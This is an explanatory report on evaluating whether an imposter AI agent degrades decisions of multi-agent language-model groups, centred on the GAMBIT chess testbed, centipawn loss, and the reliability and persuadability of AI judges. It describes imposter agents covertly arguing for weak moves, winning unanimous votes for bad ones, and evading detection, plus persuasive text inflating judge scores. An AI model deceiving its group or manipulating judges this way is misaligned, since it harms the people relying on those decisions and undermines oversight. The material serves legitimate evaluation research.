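# Measuring whether an imposter agent harms a group: decision costs and compliance rates

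## A group of AI agents, an imposter and a chess engine

An evaluator who suspects that one member of a group is working against it needs to find out whether that member makes the group's decisions worse. Here the members are AI agents, each a language model that reads what the others have written, adds its own view and helps settle on one decision. The evaluator has to find something to count, and the obvious options measure different things.

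Developers build such groups because several language models that read and correct one another often reach better answers than one model alone. Every group needs a rule for turning discussion into a decision, and *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes several. Under a consensus rule, each agent in turn agrees or disagrees with the statement before it. Under a voting rule, the agents work out their answers and then vote. In the simplest version, each agent has one vote, which it may cast for its own answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. Under a judge rule, a new, neutral agent reads everyone's final answer and writes a new one. The choice of rule affects how much a single bad member can do on its own. In a vote among four agents, it controls one ballot and must persuade the others to have any further influence.

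An imposter is a group member that argues for worse decisions while pretending to help. The other members are honest agents, which means only that they try to find the best decision. An honest agent may be bad at the task, so a poor recommendation alone does not show that an agent is an imposter.

### The GAMBIT chess games

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) introduces GAMBIT, a testbed in which four agents play one side of a chess game and must agree on every move. The researchers chose chess because a chess program can score each decision, so measuring the damage an imposter does requires no human judgement. Chess also has too many possible games for the agents to get far on memorised patterns. All four agents run on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played the best chess of the eight model configurations the researchers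 tried.

A turn runs as follows.

1. Stockfish, a free and very strong chess program, proposes four legal moves of different quality: a best one, a decent one, a mediocre one and a worst one. On some turns there are only two or three. The agents see the moves in shuffled order, without scores or labels.
2. Each agent takes one of the moves, grades it on a five-point scale from "terrible" to "good" and writes a justification.
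3. Each agent reads all four analyses, together with the board position that each move would produce, and recommends a move to the others.
4. Each agent votes for a first and a second choice. The move with the most first votes wins. Second votes break a tie, and chance breaks any tie that remains.
5. The winning move goes onto the board, the opponent replies, and the next turn begins.

On each turn, the agents see the current position but none of the earlier moves or arguments. Le Mercier and colleagues justify this by arguing that the value of a move does not depend on how the game reached that position. As a side effect, agents cannot build reputations, so an imposter cannot earn trust in one turn and exploit it in the next.

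In most of the configurations with an imposter, a random draw picks one of the four agents each turn to play the part. That agent argues in its public messages for a move it thinks is weak, called the pushed move, and then votes for it. The imposter does not see Stockfish's scores either, so it has to judge for itself which moves are bad, and it can be wrong. The study tested two versions of the imposter, an early one and a later one that the researchers selected after more rounds of search.

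The opponent is also Stockfish, limited to an Elo rating of 2200. Each game starts from an opening, a well-known sequence of first moves, which the software draws at random from a list of 1,884. The game stops once each side has made 20 moves after the opening, unless it ends sooner. If a position allows only one legal move, the software plays it without asking the agents, and the move does not count towards the 20. A game stopped at this point may have no winner yet, so the result used is the final evaluation, which is Stockfish's score for the last position from the group's side. Each configuration plays 20 games, and a given game number always starts from the same opening, whichever agents are playing.

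### Elo, engines and centipawns

An Elo rating measures a player's strength relative to other players, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent can expect to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Le Mercier and colleagues describe 2200 as roughly the rating of a national-level player and 1320 as that of an intermediate club player.

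Stockfish's Elo settings can be compared only loosely with human ratings. Each setting weakens the program's play to match a chosen Elo, on a scale that the developers calibrated with games between chess programs. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, the note accompanying the code, called the link to an outside rating list "a bit weak". Without the limit, Stockfish has no corresponding human rating. Its developers explain that measuring the gap would require a human to play the program long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

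Programs of this kind, called chess engines, try out a move, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on. An engine scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that does best against the strongest reply. Because Stockfish plays so far above human level, an evaluator can use it as an oracle, a source outside the group that gives an exact or nearly exact measure of how good each option is. Stockfish's scores are only nearly exact because no engine can search every continuation.

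GAMBIT uses Stockfish both as the weakened opponent, which influences the positions the group faces, and as the oracle that scores the group's available moves. The cost of a decision is calculated from those scores, so it stays the same even if the opponent fails to exploit a mistake.

Engines express an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The pawn is the least valuable piece, and a bishop or a knight is worth about three pawns. A score of +100 means that a side is about as well off as if it were one pawn ahead. The two sides may still have the same pieces, because a safer king or better-placed pieces also raise the score. Recent versions of Stockfish tie the unit to winning chances instead of pieces. On this scale, a side at +100 has a 50 percent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. At 0, the two sides are equally likely to win, and the game will almost certainly be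 a draw.

Centipawn loss is the engine's score for the best move minus its score for the move played. Suppose the best move scores +40, a slight advantage for the group, but the group plays a move that scores −60, a slight disadvantage. The loss is 40 − (−60) = 100 centipawns. The group has given up about a pawn's worth of advantage, even if no piece has been captured.

A group that finds the best move incurs no loss, however bad its position. If the best available move leaves the group at −500, that move has a loss of zero. The measure is useful for judging decisions because it separates the quality of a choice from the quality of the position. Chess players use it in the same way to judge their own games. In the forum thread *I've always seen this whenever I play a game*, a user posted a definition from the chess site Lichess, under which a lower loss per move is a sign of stronger play.

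Most of this applies beyond chess. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo describe a chess position as a situation with a list of legal moves, whose values come from one or more strong engines. The same subtraction works for any other set of options with a trustworthy source of values. Centipawn loss is the cost function for chess, meaning a rule that gives each decision a number for how much worse it is than the best available one.

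Centipawn loss alone does not show whether an imposter caused a bad move. As Lichess explains in its notes on a related accuracy score, Stockfish can assess how sound a move is but not how hard it was to find. A loss of 100 centipawns may come from a clever deception, or from a position in which four well-meaning agents would all have gone wrong. Groups without an imposter lose centipawns too. Showing that an imposter made a group's decisions worse than they would otherwise be therefore requires a comparison with an honest group, one that follows the same protocol with no imposter.

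### Disagreement, following and loss

Suppose that in the example turn, the imposter pushes the move at −60. Two of the three honest agents also vote for it, the third votes for the best move, at +40, and the group plays the pushed move. An evaluator with a record of this turn could measure disagreement, following or loss.

Disagreement depends only on the votes, which here split three to one. It is easy to measure because it requires neither an oracle nor knowledge of which agent is the imposter. But it is hard to interpret, because honest agents disagree about difficult positions, and a group that an imposter has completely convinced does not disagree at all.

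There are two ways to measure whether agents follow the pushed move. The compliance rate is the share of honest agents' votes that go to the pushed move, which in this turn is two out of three. The adoption rate is the share of turns in which the group's final decision is the pushed move, and this turn counts as one adoption. The group can adopt the pushed move even when most honest agents vote for another. If only one honest agent had joined the imposter while the other two voted together for the best move, the first votes would have split two against two, and second choices would have decided the result. The group could then have adopted the pushed move with a compliance rate of only one third. Le Mercier and colleagues use "compliance" both for the share of honest agents who vote with the imposter and for the group's final choice, so readers have to check which meaning applies to each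 figure.

Loss measures the group's decision, and in this turn it is 100 centipawns. An evaluator computes it from the position, the move the group played and the oracle's scores, regardless of who argued for the move. This makes loss useful when the evaluator does not know who the imposter is, but the evaluator cannot assign blame from loss alone.

Outside chess, too, agents can follow an imposter without losing anything. Le Mercier and colleagues discuss Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post. A malicious agent there first needs other agents to vote its posts up, since up-votes make a post visible. But a post could collect thousands of up-votes without the attacker obtaining anything. The researchers suggest measuring the attack's success by the average amount of data or currency the attacker obtains per agent that reads the post.

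An imposter can also harm a group without getting anyone to follow it. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent sees only part of the evidence and the group has to recover the facts by talking. The study compares groups with and without a deceptive agent, and reports both the group's outcome and individual members' votes. It counts votes for the truth separately from votes for a decoy, the false answer that the deceptive agent steers the others towards. Counting them separately is useful because deception can also work by making members uncertain. A member who gives up the right answer without settling on another has not followed the deceptive agent, but the group still has one fewer vote for the truth.

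In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, the GAMBIT researchers claimed that evaluators need to give each group decision a deterministic cost, measured against an oracle's best action, because an imposter can win high compliance by recommending good decisions. A deterministic cost is always the same for the same decision in the same situation. In chess, the cost is centipawn loss, measured against the engine's best move.

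Le Mercier and colleagues later gave the paper its present title and rewrote it to ask whether the agents should look for imposters themselves or leave that to a detector outside the discussion. They moved the criterion to an appendix, where it is one of four standards they use to compare their benchmark with earlier work. They justify it there by saying that such a cost allows precise measurement of both how well a group performs and how much an adversary degrades that performance. They require a cost that an evaluator can compute without a human or language model as judge, and they accept a plain mark of correct or incorrect.

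## Choosing a cost function for the group's decisions

Centipawn loss works because chess has an engine far stronger than the agents. For other tasks, such as writing software or choosing research projects, an evaluator needs another rule for scoring decisions.

The cost function should assign a cost to every decision, not only to the final result. Twenty GAMBIT games produce only 20 final evaluations, but at up to 20 moves each they produce about 400 decisions. The final result also depends on events outside the group's control. If the opponent blunders on the last move, the final evaluation can favor the group even though its position had been getting worse since the opening.

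The cost function should measure ordinary performance and an imposter's damage on the same scale. Le Mercier and colleagues report an average loss of 31.5 centipawns a move for one agent playing alone and 20.7 for an honest group of four. An evaluator can therefore compare an imposter's damage with the 10.8 centipawns a move that the group gained from having four members. If the damage is larger, a single agent would have played better. The compliance rate can't be used for this comparison because an agent playing alone has nobody to follow.

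The cost should also not depend on what the agents said. For example, a persuasive argument for a bad chess move does not reduce its centipawn loss. It also helps if the cost is deterministic.

Above all, the cost function has to assign a lower cost to the better of two decisions. A rule that ranked chess moves alphabetically would meet every other requirement, because it would give each move a fixed score on a single scale, regardless of the discussion. It would still be useless because alphabetical order is unrelated to the quality of a move.

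### Right-or-wrong and graded costs

Many tasks have an answer key. The simplest cost for these tasks is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average cost is the error rate. This works well when all wrong answers are equally bad, as in a multiple-choice exam.

Marking each chess move right or wrong ignores how bad the wrong moves are. Suppose the four options in a turn score +40, +35, −60 and −560 centipawns. The last three all count as wrong, although the second-best move loses 5 centipawns relative to the best and the worst loses 600. In one GAMBIT game, the imposter persuaded the group to vote unanimously for a move that lost 600 centipawns.

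Ignoring the size of errors can change which group looks worse. If, over ten turns, an honest group misses the best move six times and loses 5 centipawns each time, while a group with an imposter misses it once and loses 600 centipawns, the honest group has the higher error rate, at 60 percent compared with 10 percent. But its average loss is only 3 centipawns per turn, compared with 60 for the group with the imposter.

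Rare, large errors matter in the real games too. The agent playing alone made nine moves that lost at least 400 centipawns each, and the honest group made none. Over about 400 moves, those nine errors add at least 9 centipawns to the single agent's average loss, which is most of the 10.8-centipawn gap between it and the group. They would add little more than two percentage points to an error rate.

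A graded cost needs a better oracle than a right-or-wrong mark does, because the oracle has to get the size of each difference right as well as the order. Even Stockfish gets some of these sizes wrong. If the answer key is reliable and all wrong answers are equally bad, the right-or-wrong mark is safer.

### Nine earlier studies under the GAMBIT criterion

Le Mercier and colleagues checked nine earlier studies of deceptive or faulty agents against their criterion that the cost must not need a human or AI judge. Scoring answers as right or wrong meets this criterion. A study fails if it uses open-ended scoring, AI judges or learned text metrics (neural networks trained to rate text), even alongside an acceptable measure.

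Five studies pass, which means only that their tasks have known right answers. Le Mercier and colleagues give them the short names M-Spoiler, Flooding Spread, MA Collab. Attack, Debate-to-Detect and BlindGuard. The tasks include multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and sorting items into real and fake. A study can pass without measuring the cost of the group's decisions. BlindGuard, for example, reports how well it detects attackers and how often attacks succeed, but not that cost.

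The other four fail for different reasons:

- **Faulty Agents** scores translations with BLEURT-20, a learned text metric, although it scores code and mathematics exactly.
- **Who is the Mole?** includes an open-ended task about biographies and has a language model score personality traits. It also uses tasks with exact answers.
- **The Traitors** is a social-deduction game, in which players try to work out who among them is lying. Each game has a clear winner, but nobody can compute the best decision at a given point.
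- **This Is Your Doge** uses an AI judge on one task and exact accuracy on another.

Only some of these problems concern determinism. The result of a Traitors game stays the same each time it is checked, but the game does not give a cost for each decision. BLEURT-20 is a trained network with fixed weights, so it can give the same text the same score every time, but that score may not be right. Stockfish has also relied on a trained neural network to score positions since 2020, so being learned cannot be the decisive fault. Unlike BLEURT-20, Stockfish also searches ahead, and researchers can judge its strength by the games it wins, whereas they can check a translation metric only against people's ratings of translations.

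The fourth study shows that the rule about mixtures is harder to defend. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) examined groups of seven language models arranged in three layers. Three models respond to the question, three more read those responses and write new ones, and a final model gives the group's answer without a vote.

One of the two tasks was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each of the group's answers against a reference answer it had also written. The group's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 49.2 percent. With one deceptive agent, it fell to 37.9 percent.

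The other task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, each with four options and one correct answer. The final model could not see the passage and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. In the most severe case, the researchers also split the passage among those agents, and accuracy fell from 92.8 percent to 44.3 percent when one of them was deceptive. The final model scored 37.9 percent without the passage or any help, so one deceptive agent removed most of the accuracy the group had added.

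The two experiments differ too much for their drops, of 11.3 and 48.5 points, to show that the AI judge missed most of the harm. The attacks were similar but not identical, because the deceptive agents had different instructions on each task. The final models also differed, and one drop was in win rate against another model while the other was in accuracy.

There is no good reason to discount the QuALITY result, because the paper's use of an AI judge elsewhere doesn't make the answer key less accurate. Wolf and colleagues also counted separately how often the final model chose the option that the deceptive agent had argued for, which corresponds to the adoption rate. They point out that this differs from the error rate, since the group can also settle on another wrong option. An evaluator looking for evidence should assess each measure separately, even though a single verdict per paper keeps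 a comparison table short. The code and mathematics results in Faulty Agents and the exactly scored tasks in Who is the Mole? could then also be used as evidence.

How much the AlpacaEval result is worth depends on the kind of mistakes GPT-4 Turbo makes as a judge.

### Does the cost have to be deterministic?

Suppose there were no chess engines, and the evaluator relied on a judge whose estimates of centipawn loss were right on average but had a standard deviation of 100 centipawns. About a third of the estimates would be wrong by more than a pawn, so the evaluator could hardly tell a perfect move from a serious mistake using a single estimate.

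An average over many moves is much more reliable, because random errors partly cancel. If the evaluator scores *n* decisions by an honest group and *n* by a group with an imposter, the judge's errors give the difference between the two averages a standard error of 100 × √(2/*n*). If the imposter adds 13 centipawns to the average loss, slightly more than the honest group had gained over a single agent, the standard error must be 6.5 for the difference to equal two standard errors. That requires *n* = 2 × (100/6.5)², or about 470 decisions in each condition, compared with roughly 400 in a GAMBIT configuration.

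The calculation includes only the judge's errors. Losses would also vary between moves and between games even with a perfect judge, so the evaluator would need more decisions than calculated.

Random errors can also inflate the cost if the judge scores each option separately and the evaluator treats the highest score as the best move, because the highest score is often one that an error has raised. With four equally good moves and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 centipawns, the highest score will on average be about 103 centipawns too high. This inflation depends on the options, not on which one the group chose, so it cancels when comparing two groups on the same position and should mostly cancel when comparing them over many similar positions.

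Real AI judges vary from run to run, even with settings meant to prevent it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same material. Each judge stayed on one model version, with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Verdicts flipped between runs at rates from 0.13 to 9.7 percent, depending on the judge.

The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped 4.9 percent of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yet the same models made up its top three and its top five in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. For two noisier judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Many neighbouring places in the main judge's ranking remained uncertain, but Ayyagari attributes this to the limited number of questions, which would have caused the same problem for a deterministic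 judge.

Other experiments show how much the settings and the task matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the share of flipped verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one model, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 percent at temperature one. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 0.507, both far below the usual standard of 0.8.

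Even when a judge's scores vary this much, their averages can still rank responses correctly. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of a judge's scores for the same response grew from 0.07 to 1.01 points as the temperature rose from zero to one, but the correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. This was an easy test, with 30 responses at three widely separated levels and five scores for each response.

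Repeating a measurement does not reduce an error that is the same every time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score student essays. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000 for the same essays, even though all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Scoring an essay repeatedly made a judge's average more stable but no more accurate.

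A constant bias may not affect a comparison. If a judge scores every option 100 points too low, the difference between the best option and the chosen one is unchanged. If the judge adds 100 points to every loss, the honest group and the group with the imposter look worse by the same amount. The comparison is distorted when the bias differs between the two groups.

Sunkavalli found that replacing a judge with another version from the same model family shifted its scores by up to 133 points. An evaluator who scored the honest group before such a change and the other group after it could accidentally report a large effect that did not exist. Scoring both groups with the same version avoids this. Rescoring a fixed set of examples helps catch unannounced changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to reveal four of five shifts between versions.

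### Judges that read the imposter's argument

An imposter can also bias the cost estimate. A judge that reads the discussion sees the imposter's argument for the move it is pushing, and an argument that convinced three honest agents may convince the judge too. The judge would then set the cost too low on the turns where the imposter succeeded, and running more games would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

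In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence on 14 AI judges. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

The judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7 percent when they saw a plain justification, and 28.6 percent when they saw a step-by-step account of the reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect, with a rejection rate of 29.9 percent. Judges accepted answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39 percent of the time when those answers came with a plausible explanation.

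Explanations also led the judges to accept more of the correct answers. Cai and colleagues found no clear change in the judges' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With plain justifications, the judges accepted 87.4 percent of right answers and 70.3 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 17.1 points, compared with 19.1 points without explanations. Explanations mainly made the judges more lenient, and if they were equally lenient towards both groups, the effect would largely cancel in a comparison.

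Those gaps are small. If a group's true accuracy fell by 10 points, judges with a gap of 17.1 points would register a fall of only 1.7 points. Unequal explanations would make the judges even less reliable. They accepted 76.7 percent of right answers that came without an explanation, only 6.4 points more than wrong answers with a plain explanation. An imposter that explains its choices better than the honest agents do could hide much of the damage from such judges.

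Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the GAMBIT agents, was one of two exceptions. It rejected 61.5 percent of wrong answers that came without an explanation, and slightly more with each kind of explanation. But when Le Mercier and colleagues had it read complete chess discussions and identify the imposter, it missed 61 percent of the imposters, mostly because it took an apparently sincere argument for a plausible move as a sign of honesty. Identifying an imposter is a different task from scoring a move, but the result is a reason not to assume that the model resists persuasion in general.

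Mathematics offers a cleaner test because persuasive language cannot make a wrong solution more correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added such language to solutions with deliberate errors. All 14 judges were susceptible, and scores rose by up to 8 percent. The most effective technique was to suggest that a high score would be consistent with the judge's earlier assessments. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution raised scores less reliably, in 11 of 24 combinations of judge and test set. A transcript of a group discussion can influence a judge in a similar way, since it often shows a real majority.

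The open-weight judges in this experiment, whose weights anyone can download, were deterministic under the test conditions, but persuasive text raised their scores. Hwang and colleagues thus show directly that a cost can be perfectly repeatable and still be open to manipulation.

To keep the discussion from influencing the judge, an evaluator can show it only the situation and the options, in random order and without saying which agent preferred which. The judge may still make the same mistakes as the agents, especially if it runs on the same model. For example, it may favor a bad move that the honest agents would have favored before anyone argued for it.

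This precaution is not enough when the group's decision is a piece of writing. In *This Is Your Doge*, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared final answers on AlpacaEval, and those answers could contain the deceptive agent's arguments. If the arguments swayed the judge, the fall in the win rate understates the harm. The fall could also overstate the harm, if the deceptive agent made the answers clumsier but no less true and the judge marked them down for it. The win rate alone cannot show which of these happened.

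To find out whether an imposter makes a group's decisions worse on average, the evaluator needs a cost that tracks the quality of decisions and does not respond to the imposter's arguments. The cost does not have to be deterministic, but determinism helps in other ways. Other researchers can check the figures, nobody can rerun the judge until it gives a convenient answer, and a score for a single move is meaningful on its own. Because Stockfish has all these properties, it is easy to credit determinism with benefits that come from Stockfish being accurate and unaffected by the imposter's arguments.

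### Decisions that no oracle can score

For some decisions, the evaluator must rely on judgement. Nobody can compute which of two research proposals is better, and carrying out both might take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a test from such choices, using the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers as the answer key.

Researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of researchers from another pair an estimated 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Partners persuading each other cannot fully explain the rise, because the comparison was with researchers outside the pair. For the final test, Baig and colleagues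 kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on these was 77 percent.

Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, the highest rate of any AI model. With so few comparisons, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

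These figures give an idea of how hard it would be to measure an imposter's effect on a group that picks research projects. Suppose the group always chooses between two proposals, and a judge identifies the better one with probability *p*, with errors unrelated to the imposter. If the imposter raises the share of bad choices by some amount, the share that the judge counts as bad rises by only 2*p* − 1 times that amount. The measured increase is therefore 54 percent of the real one when the judge is 77 percent accurate, and 20 percent when the judge is 60 percent accurate.

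The number of decisions required is proportional to the inverse square of that fraction. Compared with a perfect judge, the 77 percent judge needs at least 3.4 times as many decisions and the 60 percent judge at least 25 times as many. A large study with human judges might be feasible, but one that relied on the best AI model in the test would be very expensive.

Even this is probably optimistic. Experts can share a mistake, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee being right. The filtering also removed the close calls, which a careful imposter would target most. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time per proposal might well improve the judgements, but it would make each one more expensive.

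An evaluator could look at what researchers went on to do instead of asking for opinions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely AI agents anticipate which work a research community later builds on, which problems it pursues and which approaches it develops. But the paper warns that the degree of match does not imply high or low quality. As a cost function, this measure would penalise an imposter for steering the group towards a good idea that everyone else had neglected, and miss the harm in steering it towards a fashionable dead end.

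If the group can run its experiments, a better option is to define the cost as the shortfall from the best result by human experts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, provides that result for each task, along with a deliberately weak submission as a second reference point. At least two experts try each task, with the same limits on computing power and time. A group might beat the experts and get a negative cost, but two groups could still be compared. The larger drawback is that a submission can involve many decisions, and a single score does not show which of them went wrong.

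### Exact costs outside ordinary chess play

In a few tasks, such as chess endgames, an evaluator needs neither judges nor estimates. Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Programmers build them by working backwards from positions where the game is over, so the results contain no estimation error. With a tablebase as the oracle, a move has a cost if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

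A tablebase is exact, but it could score few of the moves in GAMBIT games, which stop 20 moves after the opening, when the board usually has far more than the seven pieces a tablebase can handle. It also gives a cost of zero to every move in a lost position, and to any move that keeps a theoretical win but makes that win much harder for the group to find.

In software, a more practical case, an evaluator can run the group's code against a set of tests and use the share of failed tests as the cost. The result does not depend on how persuasively anyone argued for the code. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. Code can pass them all and still have a security flaw, or be so tangled that the next programmer cannot safely change it. An imposter that argued for such flaws would appear harmless. Tests can also be run only on working code, so the evaluator cannot measure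 the separate cost of an early design decision without having the alternatives built as well.

When an optimisation problem has a known best solution, we can calculate the cost of each decision. Suppose a group plans a delivery route one road at a time, and a solver can find the shortest complete route from any point in the planning. The cost of a decision is how much it lengthens the shortest route still available. If the best possible route is 100 kilometres long and the group's first choice rules out everything shorter than 104 kilometres, that choice costs 4 kilometres. The second choice keeps the 104-kilometre route available and costs nothing. The third raises the minimum to 110 kilometres and costs 6. If the group makes no more mistakes, its final route is 110 kilometres long, and the costs of its decisions add up to the 10 kilometres it wasted.

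Centipawn losses do not add up as simply, because the opponent moves in between and the engine revises its estimates as the game goes on. The route planner's costs, however, reflect only the requirements given to the solver. If nobody has specified that a customer must receive a parcel before noon, a route that arrives at three o'clock can have a cost of zero. If an imposter persuaded the group to leave out that requirement before any decisions were scored, the costs would not include the resulting harm.

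## Computing centipawn loss and checking the engine's scores

Centipawn loss takes only one subtraction per move, but the engine's settings affect both of the scores that go into it.

### The calculation

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose one version of the engine, and fix how deep it searches, how many processor threads it uses and how much memory it has. Keep these settings for every game by every group.
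2. Clear the engine's memory and load the position that the group faced.
3. Have the engine score all the available moves in one search, from the side of the player whose turn it is.
4. Give forced checkmates a fixed score, such as +1,000 or −1,000 centipawns, and cap all other scores at the same limits.
5. Subtract the score of the chosen move from the score of the best move. If the result is negative, record a loss of zero.

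As a formula, with V standing for a move's score after step 4:

loss = max(0, V(best) − V(chosen))

Stockfish scores a position from the side of the player to move, so its score after the group's move is from the opponent's side, and the evaluator has to reverse the sign. In the earlier example, the best move scored +40 and the group's move −60. After the group's move, Stockfish reports +60 because the opponent is ahead. Reversing the sign gives the correct loss of 40 − (−60) = 100. If the evaluator forgets to do this, the result is 40 − 60 = −20, which step 5 turns into zero, and a bad move is recorded as perfect. Checking the negative results before discarding them can catch this error. A few small ones are normal, but many large ones suggest a programming error.

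Centipawn loss can come out slightly negative when the two scores come from different searches. The engine sees a little further into the game when it starts searching after the move instead of before it, and may find something the earlier search missed. The move played can then seem better than the best move. In an annotated GAMBIT screenshot, Le Mercier and colleagues point out such a shift between a move's score as a candidate and the board's score after the group plays it.

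Replacing negative results with zeros also inflates the average loss of a group that plays well. Suppose a group always plays the best move, and the difference between the two scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centipawns. The positive errors stay and the negative ones become zero, so the group's average loss is about 4 centipawns instead of zero. Moves with a large real loss are hardly affected, because their results seldom fall below zero. The gap between a careful group and a careless one therefore looks slightly smaller than it is. Scoring all the candidates in a single search avoids the problem, since no move can then outscore the one at the top of the list.

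Step 4 is necessary because engines report a forced checkmate as a number of moves, not in centipawns. Since version 16, Stockfish has also given a score of about 20,000 centipawns (200 pawns) to positions from which it can reach a win listed in an endgame tablebase. GAMBIT's honest group made 314 recorded decisions out of a possible 400, because some games ended early. A single uncapped loss of 20,000 centipawns would have added 64 to the group's average loss, which was only 20.7.

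Le Mercier and colleagues cap the loss at 1,000 centipawns, which can give a different result from capping the scores at ±1,000. Suppose a group is ahead by 2,500 centipawns and plays a move that leaves it ahead by 1,200. The loss is 1,300, which is capped at 1,000. If the scores were capped instead, both positions would count as +1,000 and the loss would be zero. Zero is more sensible here, because the group should win easily either way. Capping the scores allows a loss of up to 2,000, but only for a move that turns a won game into a lost one.

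### Depth and the number of moves scored

In GAMBIT, Stockfish 16 searched to depth 18 and listed the 20 best moves in each position, and the software selected up to four of them for the agents. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let language models choose any legal move and scored their moves with Stockfish 17 at depth 20, using one thread.

Depth counts half-moves, so depth 18 nominally means nine moves by each side, but Stockfish abandons or shortens lines that look poor and follows others, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. According to Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. Skipping the rest lets it search that deep, but it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would find. Versions also differ in what they skip, so the same depth in two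 versions may not involve the same amount of searching.

The developers describe depth 24 as shallow analysis, and both studies searched less deeply than that. Sample output in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the manual for controlling the engine, shows how scores change with depth. For the starting position, the score of the best move rises from +18 at depth 1 to +58 at depth 4, falls to +25 at depth 10 and reaches +38 at depth 12. The engine's preferred first move also changes several times. Changes of this size are small compared with the loss of a rook, but they matter a lot for the best-move rate, the share of turns in which the group picks the engine's first choice, because a few centipawns can reverse the order of two good moves.

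Asking the engine for a long list of moves makes the best move's score less reliable, because part of the search goes to the others. In an example from the same manual, a search to depth 5 ranks a queen's pawn move first at +58 when the engine lists one move, but a king's pawn move first at +30 when it lists two. The developers recommend listing only one. An evaluator who needs scores for the other moves can't follow that advice, but can search deeper to compensate.

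GAMBIT's list also limited the harm an imposter could do, because many positions have more than 20 legal moves and the list left out the very worst of them. For three of the four tiers, the median loss was 32 centipawns for a decent move, 59 for a mediocre one and 514 for a worst one. Persuading a group to play a mediocre move instead of a decent one therefore did little harm, but a single worst-tier move lost the group as much as many smaller errors combined.

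Some figures also can't be compared across studies because the agents choose moves in different ways. GAMBIT's honest group picked the best move 69.1 percent of the time. In LLM Chess, OpenAI's o4-mini did so 19.5 percent of the time at its medium reasoning setting. Both the models and the tasks differ. A player choosing at random finds the best of four moves 25 percent of the time, and the best of 30 about 3 percent of the time.

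### Two moves from GAMBIT games

The unanimous vote for a move that lost 600 centipawns came at move 31 of a game in which the agents played Black. The engine's first choice was Ra8, which moves a rook to the square a8. The imposter argued that this would lead to an exchange of pieces and leave one of Black's pawns weak in the endgame, and recommended the queen move Qa6 instead. The calculation is

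V(Ra8) − V(Qa6) = 600.

At move 24 of another game, the engine's first choice was the rook move Rf5. The imposter called it a catastrophic blunder and pushed a different rook move, Re2. The loss for Re2 is

V(Rf5) − V(Re2) = 351.

Le Mercier and colleagues call a move a blunder if it loses at least 400 centipawns. By this definition, Qa6 is a blunder and Re2 is not, although Re2 lost more than the value of a bishop. They acknowledge that the threshold is their own convention. Stockfish has no blunder threshold, and websites that label moves as blunders add the labels afterwards. An evaluator who reports only the number of blunders would miss Re2.

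### Getting the same score twice

Fixing Stockfish's version and search depth is not enough to guarantee a deterministic loss for each decision, although Le Mercier and colleagues describe Stockfish 16 at depth 18 as giving one.

When the engine uses several threads, they search at the same time and share a table of results, called the hash table. What one thread finds in the table depends on how far the others have got. H. G. Muller explains in the forum discussion *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic* that this timing is unpredictable because the threads compete for the processor with everything else running on the computer. In another forum discussion, *stockfish different evaluation values*, two runs on the same position produced different best moves, scored at −52 and −50. A difference of 2 centipawns barely affects the loss, but if the group had played one of those moves,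 its choice would have counted as the best move in one run and not in the other.

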